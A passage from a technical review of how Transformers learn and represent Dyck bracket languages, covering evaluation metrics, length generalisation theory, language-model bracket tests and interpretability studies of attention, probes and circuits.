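The start token made no noticeable difference in their experiments, which seems to contradict the 2020 results. Two features of the set-up may explain this. First, their proofs show that a network can do without the token if the first two brackets differ, and only one string in 16 in the Dyck-8 data begins with the same bracket twice. Second, their accuracy measure ignores the positions where a start token is most useful.

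### What a closing-bracket score leaves out

At each position, both of these papers score the network by dividing the probability it gives to the correct closing bracket by the total it gives to all closing brackets. If the correct bracket gets 0.45, the other closing brackets 0.05 and the opening brackets 0.5, the score is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

The score therefore depends only on how well the network picks the type of closing bracket. When no bracket is open, no type is correct, so the score doesn't measure whether the network rules out closing brackets. A start token should help most in this case. With one bracket type, the score is 1 whatever the network does.

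Accuracy averaged over brackets also overstates how well a network handles whole strings. If a network closed 99.9 per cent of brackets correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all 700 closing brackets of a 1,400-symbol string right only about half the time. Yao and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its score exceeds 0.8, then weight each distance between partners by how often it occurs, so nearby pairs dominate the result. They weight by frequency because some long distances occur only once, and report that weighting all distances equally gave similar findings.

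*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) deals with this problem by scoring only pairs at least ten positions apart. Its two-layer, one-head networks, trained on 10,000 strings of Dyck-(20,10), correctly closed 98.2 to 100 per cent of such pairs at widths of 16, 32 and 64, on test strings from the same distribution. Within the range of its data, then, gradient descent reliably finds weights that let the network look up distant opening brackets.

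Recognition also requires a network to carry information about an early error to the end of the string. Next-symbol prediction on valid strings neither trains nor tests this ability. Hayakawa and Sato proved theorems about recognition and generation but trained networks only for generation, so their experiments bear on the three-layer generator and not the recogniser.

### Networks trained to accept or reject

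In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object to this mismatch in general. They argue that formal language theory is about machines that accept or reject strings, so experiments meant to test its claims should train networks to do that. They trained networks this way on 18 languages, including Dyck-(2,3).

Half of the training strings belonged to the language. The candidates for the other half were split evenly between random strings, which are usually easy to reject, and valid strings with a few random insertions, deletions or replacements. The training set had 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. All networks had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. The Transformers had a causal mask, a start token and sinusoidal position encodings.

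The figures below are percentages of Dyck-(2,3) test strings that each type of network classified correctly. A coin toss would get about 50.

| | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten runs, validation strings up to length 40 | 70 | 95 | 91 |
| Best of 40 runs, validation strings up to length 80 | 82 | 100 | 98 |

This reverses the ranking that Yao and colleagues found. Dyck-(2,3) has only 15 possible stacks, so a recurrent network has few states to tell apart, and a rule that works for 40 symbols also works for 500 if the states stay distinct. The Transformer, however, has to average over and search through a prefix up to twelve times longer than any it was trained on.

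The Transformer's loss was highest on invalid strings one or two edits away from a valid one, although the training set contained many of these. Extra training signals, such as predicting the next symbol or the set of legal next symbols, did not help consistently across languages. Larger networks did not help in most cases either.

Bhattamishra and colleagues used gradient descent to train accurate two-layer recognisers for Dyck-(2,2). However, Butoi and colleagues show that training on short strings seldom yields a recogniser that works on long ones. Their sinusoidal position encodings may be part of the cause, since Yao and colleagues had already found that such encodings failed beyond the training length.

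### Eight times the training length

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* tries many more architectures. As in the 2020 work, the network must predict the set of legal next symbols at every position, and a single mistake makes the whole string count as wrong. These predictions also determine whether a string belongs to the language, so this score comes much closer to measuring recognition than a closing-bracket score does.

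The first experiment trained four-layer Transformers on up to 65,536 strings and tested them on strings of the same length. A length counted as solved if at least one of five seeds passed 90 per cent. With nesting limited to depth 4, the networks solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every length up to 256. Without a depth limit, they solved both only up to length 64. So training can have difficulty even when the test strings are the same length as the training strings, on a language that a network with nearly the same number of layers can express.

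The second experiment trained on lengths 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and position encoding with five seeds each. No combination generalised to length 256 on Dyck-2, with or without a depth limit, or on depth-limited Dyck-1. The only success was a single seed on unlimited Dyck-1, in a medium-sized network with no position encoding and a start token. The five-layer network gets its order information the same way, which is encouraging, but this was one run out of 135.

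Uniform attention computes the average d/i, where d is the depth and i the position, which may explain why the unlimited version of Dyck-1 extended to longer strings and the limited one did not. Without a limit, the legal next symbols depend only on whether d is zero, and the sign of the average shows that at any length. With a limit of 4, the network must also detect when d is exactly 4, because no bracket may open then, and the average at that depth shrinks as the string gets longer.

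Several differences could plausibly explain why Yao and colleagues got near-perfect scores. Their test strings were at most twice as long as their training strings, rather than eight times as long. Their training strings were already hundreds of symbols long, and they scored each bracket separately.

### Predicting which languages will extend

Researchers have proposed several theories to predict when a Transformer trained on short strings will work on long ones. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replace gradient descent with an idealised learner that selects the least complex Transformer that fits every input up to some length. They prove that this learner generalises to longer inputs if a program in a variant of C-RASP, the programming language based on counting, can solve the task.

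This covers Dyck-1 and depth-limited Dyck-2, but not unlimited Dyck-2. The five-layer network does not solve the unlimited case, because training only on short strings does not favour the large attention constants that long strings require.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments on a range of regular languages, Transformers generalised reliably to much longer strings when the language had such a program, while accuracy on the other languages collapsed soon after the training length.

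By this criterion, learning of bracket languages with a depth limit should extend to longer strings, yet the 27 architectures above and the recognisers of Butoi and colleagues did poorly on them. The prediction and these results are compatible if the training strings were too short. The idealised learner succeeds once it has seen all inputs up to some sufficient length, and that length may be far greater than 32.

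*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP programs of depth two, no algorithm can compute in general a training length sufficient for generalisation to longer strings. Earlier work had found an explicit formula for a restricted family of such programs, but the paper shows that this family cannot express the depth-limited Dyck languages. Neither result therefore gives a sufficient training length for these languages, though they may not need enormous training strings.

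*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee, about the number of training strings needed. It studies a learner that draws all the weights at random from a finite set of values and redraws them until the network makes no mistakes on the training strings. If a small network can solve the task, some draws for a larger network contain that small network, along with surplus weights that do not interfere. The more common such draws are, the fewer training strings the learner needs.

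For Dyck-1, the analysis starts from a C-RASP program with seven operations and nine variables. A network of L layers and width w needs a number of training strings proportional to L·w/ε to get the error rate below ε. Counting all the weights would give L·w², which is much larger for wide networks.

However, the constants in their formula are large. For seven layers, a width of 256 and only three possible values per weight, it requires at least 18 million strings to reach an error of 1 per cent. The 2020 networks had the same width and learned Dyck-1 from 32,000 strings. The learner is also useless in practice, because it would almost never find a correct network by chance. The theorem assumes that test strings come from the same distribution as the training strings, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on longer strings.

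### Language models on bracket tasks

Large language models are trained on code, formulas and prose that contain brackets, but not specifically on Dyck-k. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested how well seven of them close between one and four nested parentheses. The models had to produce all the closing parentheses as a single token, so they had to get the count right in one step. All seven scored 99 or 100 per cent on one and two parentheses, but their scores varied widely on three and four.

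| Model | Three parentheses, % correct | Four parentheses, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 83 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98 | 87 |

The largest GPT-2 did worst on three parentheses, so size alone does not help. The last two rows compare Llama 2 with CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code. Llama 2 closes four parentheses 1% of the time, and CodeLlama does so 87% of the time. The two have essentially the same architecture, so the architecture could already do the task and the difference came from training.

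*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* tested five pretrained models on its own version of the task, giving them a plain-language description and three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, none reached 90 per cent on any Dyck language at length 128. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the paper's other tasks at that length but failed on Dyck. The paper attributes this to the answer format, which requires the set of legal symbols after every position. A yes-or-no question might well have been easier.

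Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, did ask for a yes or no. They gave five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, strings of 2 to 500 brackets of three types and let them reason at length before answering whether the nesting was correct. They fitted the accuracy at length n with the curve

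p(n) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) · exp(−n/ν)

Here p0 is the accuracy for very short strings, p∞ is the accuracy approached for long ones, and ν sets how quickly accuracy gets there. Larger models had a larger ν, but ν grew more slowly than the number of parameters. For brackets, the fit was better when each model had its own p∞.

A reasoning model can write out the stack one symbol at a time, so a fixed number of layers is no obstacle in principle. A small, constant chance of error at each symbol would produce the exponential shape; if that chance were 1 per cent, ν would be about 100. Laber and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their models date from early 2025, so the curve is weak evidence of how far the strongest models of late 2026 would get.

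## Do trained models use the constructed procedure?

Trained networks sometimes behave like the hand-built ones. In the two-layer Transformers that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained, the second layer often put nearly all its attention on the innermost unclosed bracket, or on the start token if no bracket was open. The generator that Yao and colleagues constructed does the same in its second layer, and they say their construction explains the finding. The pattern was less regular in deeper strings, which fits their suspicion that the depth code is hard to learn.

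*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* tests whether trained networks depend on this pattern, and finds that its two-layer, one-head networks do look up the matching bracket. The second layer puts at least 98 per cent of its attention on the correct opening bracket, compared with about 1.3 per cent under uniform attention. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random one lowered it by 1.4.

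We can't tell how a network finds a matching bracket just from seeing that it looks the bracket up. One additional training run produced an equally accurate network whose first layer did this specialised lookup. The constructed procedure needs a layer of counting before the search, so that network presumably uses a different method.

### Different attention, same predictions

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* gives the main argument against inferring a model's algorithm from its attention patterns. It examines which second layers predict the next symbol optimally at every length in two-layer networks for Dyck-(k,D) whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth.

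The answer is a condition on pairs of matching brackets. Let score(q, x) be the attention score that a closing bracket q gives to token x. The attention is balanced if, for every matching pair of an opening bracket x and a closing bracket y,

score(q, x) − score(q, y)

is the same for every closing bracket q. The paper proves that an optimal network must be balanced, provided every bracket's value vector survives normalisation. Conversely, for any balanced attention pattern, suitable values and a large enough feed-forward block make the network optimal.

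Balance is useful because it lets matched pairs cancel. For example, a model could attend uniformly to the start token and the prefix `([]{}`, with a separate direction in the value space for each combination of bracket type and depth. If each closing bracket's value is the negative of its partner's, `[` cancels `]` and `{` cancels `}` in the average, which leaves only the start token and `(`. Layer normalisation removes the common factor of 1/6, and the feed-forward block can then determine that `)` may come next.

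Suppose that every closing bracket gives `[` five times as much attention as `]`. If the designer makes the value of `]` five times as large, the pair still cancels and the prediction does not change. An attention map shows only the weights, not the values, so it would highlight `[` even though that bracket is already closed and the pair has no net effect on the output.

The proof that balance is necessary inserts more and more copies of a matched pair into a prefix. If each `[]` left a small residue in the sum, the residue from enough copies would outweigh everything else. The prefixes `(` and `{`, each followed by thousands of copies of `[]`, would then produce almost the same vector, although the first must be closed with `)` and the second with `}`.

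This half of the theorem doesn't cover networks whose first layer also passes on position. Such a network can select the latest bracket at a given depth without satisfying the balance condition. The generator of Yao and colleagues, for example, violates the condition and still predicts correctly.

A second theorem shows that in nearly optimal networks, the residue of a pair must shrink in proportion to 1/N for strings of length N. But with two bracket types, a depth limit of 4 and even odds of opening or closing, it requires the loss at 33 brackets to be within about 2 × 10^(−40) of the optimum. No real training run comes close to that, so the theorem explains what networks should tend towards but doesn't constrain any particular trained network.

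The two-layer, one-head networks trained on Dyck-(2,4) all closed at least 97 per cent of brackets correctly on strings like the training data, but most of their attention patterns did not single out the innermost unclosed bracket. The paper measured how much these patterns varied by averaging the squared differences between the attention maps of networks from 40 random initialisations on one 16-bracket prefix.

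| Network | Average difference between two maps |
|---|---|
| With position encoding | 2.20 |
| Without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to supply type and depth | 0.24 |
| Purely random attention maps | 2.85 |

The attention patterns from two ordinary training runs differed almost as much as two random patterns. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform also learned the task, with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Some networks were trained with a penalty for predictions that change when a block of matched brackets is put in front of the string. The penalty made attention more balanced and improved accuracy on much longer strings, as the theory predicts.

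These results seem to conflict with the sharply focused attention described above, but the languages differ. With two bracket types and strings of fewer than 28 symbols, many shortcuts reach 97 per cent, whereas the networks with focused attention had to handle at least 20 types and strings of up to 512 symbols. Harder data may leave fewer ways to succeed, but neither paper tests this.

The same paper shows that individual weight matrices can be just as uninformative. A large enough random network can approximate any given smaller Transformer once some of its weights are set to zero. Whichever matrix one chooses, two networks pruned this way from the same random network can share that matrix and still compute different functions.

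### Attention as a clue

Attention maps can still help to predict behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of one bracket type. Every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a rule that checks the nesting and a rule that only compares the totals both fitted all the training data. The two rules give different answers on strings such as `)(`, which the networks never saw in training. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same task as an example of training data that do not determine which algorithm a model learns.

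One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Some networks with two or three layers had heads whose attention distinguished the positions where the count had gone negative. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so attention on familiar data predicted behaviour on unfamiliar data.

When Li and colleagues forced every head to attend uniformly, the effect depended on the type of head. Networks with heads that always attended to the positions with a negative count became worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Networks with heads that attended to those positions only if the final count was also negative became better at it. This second attention pattern therefore made networks worse at applying the nesting rule, even though it predicted that they would follow it.

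On strings like the training data, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average. A network can evidently get familiar strings right in several ways, so if an intervention does no harm on those strings, that is only weak evidence that the mechanism is unimportant.

A network can track nesting even if its attention maps show no stack pattern, because uniform attention is enough. If the maps do show one, it is worth blocking the highlighted connections to see whether the predictions change.

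### The bracket counter in a weight-sparse model

Some trained models do count by averaging. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes language models trained on Python code with nearly all weights forced to zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it easier to trace how the model does a task. For each task, the researchers removed as many units as possible while keeping the model's performance, and called what remained a circuit.

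One of their tasks is to decide whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`, which depends on whether it sits inside another list. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three entries of the token's vector, which act as bracket detectors.
2. A head in layer 2 adds up these entries and averages the result over the context. Its keys are constant and its query is almost zero, so it attends uniformly. It writes the average into one entry, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth.
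3. A head in layer 4 uses that entry as its query. It normally attends to one fixed token, but when the list depth is large enough, the attention moves to the brackets and the head's output favours `]]`.

The softmax in the third step works as a threshold. The softmax in the last layer of Hayakawa and Sato's five-layer network works the same way, with the start token receiving the attention until an error has a higher score.

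| | Circuit in the sparse model | Five-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | `[` tokens | opening minus closing brackets, of any type |
| How it counts | uniform average over the context | uniform average over the prefix |
| Correction for position | none | start token and layer normalisation |
| Use of the result | threshold between two depths | search for an opening bracket at the right depth |
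| Bracket types | one | any number |

The important difference is that the trained model, unlike the hand-built networks, does not correct for context length. Its list-depth entry holds a number of brackets divided by the length of the context, so the same depth gives different values in contexts of different lengths. Suppose the model chooses `]]` when this value is above 0.15. A nested list with two `[` in 10 tokens gives 0.2, and the model chooses `]]`. Two `[` in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is below the 0.1 that a flat list gives in 10 tokens, so the model should wrongly choose `]`.

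Gao and colleagues found that the model stopped predicting `]]` when they made nested lists longer, and that the errors tracked the size of the list-depth entry. They also put an unmatched `[` in a code comment before a flat list, which raised the average and made the model close the list with `]]`. They derived both attacks from the circuit before testing them, which supports their explanation much more strongly than fitting it to known errors would.

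The long-list attack also worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability. This suggests that they also rely on an average, but they may not use the same circuit, since any mechanism that uses the uncorrected quotient would fail in the same way.

The description of the circuit also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 feed-forward neurons that contribute, and it includes nothing that subtracts closing brackets. If the model doesn't subtract them either, lists that are already closed should also raise the reading, which would be easy to test.

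*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) finds a similar average by translating trained networks into short programs. One network, with a single layer of width 16, handles one bracket type nested at most two deep. Its program takes an average of the tokens so far, with weights that depend on the tokens, and applies a function to the result at each position. The program reproduces the network's predictions. With one bracket type, a network does not need to find each bracket's partner, so these two studies support the counting half of the constructed procedure but do not test the search.

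### Brackets in larger pretrained models

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied several bracket types at once in Pythia-1B, a 16-layer language model. They identified 26 of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the circuit for choosing a closing bracket and sorted them into five stages. Layer 0 encodes the token, and components in layers 1 to 5 update a representation of the stack. Five heads in layers 7 to 14 read the required type. A feed-forward block in layer 11 turns that type into a closing bracket, and the blocks in the last three layers adjust the final prediction.

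To test the second stage, they fitted a 24-dimensional code for the stack. Each slot adds a contribution to the code that depends on whether the slot is occupied and by which type of bracket. Removing this code from the components that write it lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, whereas accuracy stayed between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent when they removed random subspaces of the same size.

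The five-layer network has no such code because none of its vectors holds the whole stack. Pythia-1B's code looks more like the sum left in a balanced network after matched pairs cancel, which has one term for each unclosed bracket. Ji and colleagues did not test whether Pythia-1B builds its code by cancelling pairs.

The circuit also accounts for only part of the model's ability, which is itself weak. Keeping only the stack code and three other fitted codes preserved 76 per cent of the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. In 77 per cent of its errors, the model predicted an opening bracket where the test's answer was a closing one, though an opening bracket is usually legal there.

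*Failure by Interference* finds even less evidence of a single procedure in seven models tested on closing one to four parentheses. It measured how much each head and feed-forward neuron contributes directly to the final prediction. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were at least 70 per cent accurate on just one of the four tasks, 6 on two tasks and one on all four. That head was almost always right and was more accurate than the full model.

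So some components of the model produced the right answer, but less reliable ones could outweigh them. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent on the tasks they had failed. The method covers only the last step of the computation, so it does not show whether the best head relies on a count.

### From a construction to a claim about a model

Hayakawa and Sato's construction proves that a Transformer with five layers and width O(log k) can recognise Dyck-k on strings of up to 1,000 brackets. This remains true whatever trained networks do. The proof holds only under its assumptions, so it does not contradict Hahn's lemma on soft attention.

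A construction also gives researchers a hypothesis to test in trained models. Without it, they would have little reason to look for depth encoded as an angle, or for attention that favours the nearest bracket at one particular depth.

The construction does not show that an accurate trained model uses the same procedure. A model could attend uniformly, with values that cancel, or focus its attention on the matching bracket, and make the same predictions either way, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two. A model may also share only part of the procedure, for example by averaging to count depth and then simply comparing the depth with a threshold.

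A construction does not show that training would find its weights. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* checked seven theories of what Transformers can do against trained networks, and found that predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. It attributes this partly to the use of handmade weights in many predictions of ease. But a trained network can fail on a task that its architecture can perform, as with PARITY, so a model's failure on brackets doesn't count against a construction.

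The step to natural language is larger still, because sentences, unlike bracket strings, mostly don't mark where each part of their structure opens and closes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* includes a small experiment on subject–verb agreement, in which the network must match a verb to its subject across up to three intervening phrases. In three of four training runs, blocking one attention connection from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. But the sentences come from a template with a single subject, so the network can look up the subject without counting depth.

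### Three tests for a particular model

The easiest test is to read depth from a model's internal vectors, but it is also the easiest to misjudge. It usually relies on a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity from those vectors. Ji and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict depth well from an untrained Pythia-1B, with an R² of 0.86 (where 1 is perfect). This is not surprising, because a random network mixes information about earlier tokens and depth is just a difference between two token counts. Probe results from a trained model therefore need to be compared with results from an untrained copy.

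A better probe would distinguish a depth angle from an uncorrected average. It would be trained on short prefixes and tested on longer ones with the same depths. If the model stores the average, the predicted depth should shrink as the prefix gets longer, but it should stay the same if the model stores a depth angle. The probe should choose among the possible depths instead of fitting a straight line, because depth angles are points on a circle, which are easy to tell apart but do not lie on a line.

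Interventions test whether the model uses the depth it stores. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* deleted the directions that its probes had found, and accuracy barely fell. The network could still use depth earlier, because the probes read the output of the last block, after the search for the matching bracket is over. By then, even the generator of Yao and colleagues no longer needs depth to choose the closing type. When the paper removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of the search, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89.

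Removing the direction that a probe uses to read depth can also leave the depth information in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed that direction, trained a new probe on what was left and found that it was as accurate as the original. This can happen in the five-layer network because it stores separate codes for d and d + 1, so depth can still be read from one after the other is erased.

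Jiang's remedy is to remove a direction, train a new probe and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang then deletes all these directions at once and compares the loss of accuracy with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. In two pretrained models, deleting the directions reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent, while deleting random subspaces reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Jiang trained the models to output quantities such as depth, so the experiment validates the method but does not show that models use depth to match brackets. The method also misses anything that a linear probe cannot read.

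Replacing the depth is more informative than deleting it, because the constructed search should then produce an unusual output. After `([{}` the depth is 2 and the next closing bracket should be `]`. If a researcher overwrites the depth at the last position with the code for 1, a network that searches by depth should fetch `(` and predict `)`. With the code for 3, it should fetch `{` and predict `}`, although that bracket is already closed. A network that stores the stack has nothing in its third slot at this point, so it should not favour `}`.

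The last test, like that of Gao and colleagues, uses inputs on which averaging fails. With several bracket types, different prefixes test different parts of the procedure. In the table, m is large, and the last two columns come from the constructions' formulas.

| Prefix | Next closing bracket | Uncorrected average | Depth angle and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([`, then m copies of `{}` | `]` | Depth reading falls from 1 to 1/(m + 1) | Depth code does not change |
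| m copies of `()`, then `[{}` | `]` | Depth reading falls to 1/(2m + 3) | `[` becomes hard to separate from earlier `(`, which favours `)` |
| m copies of `[`, then `{}` | `]` | Reading is close to 1 at all large depths | Depths m and m + 1 become hard to separate, which favours `}` |

The type of error is more informative than the error rate here. A model that runs out of precision while searching by depth should make the mistakes in the last column, whereas one that is just less accurate on long inputs should make mistakes across all the closing brackets.
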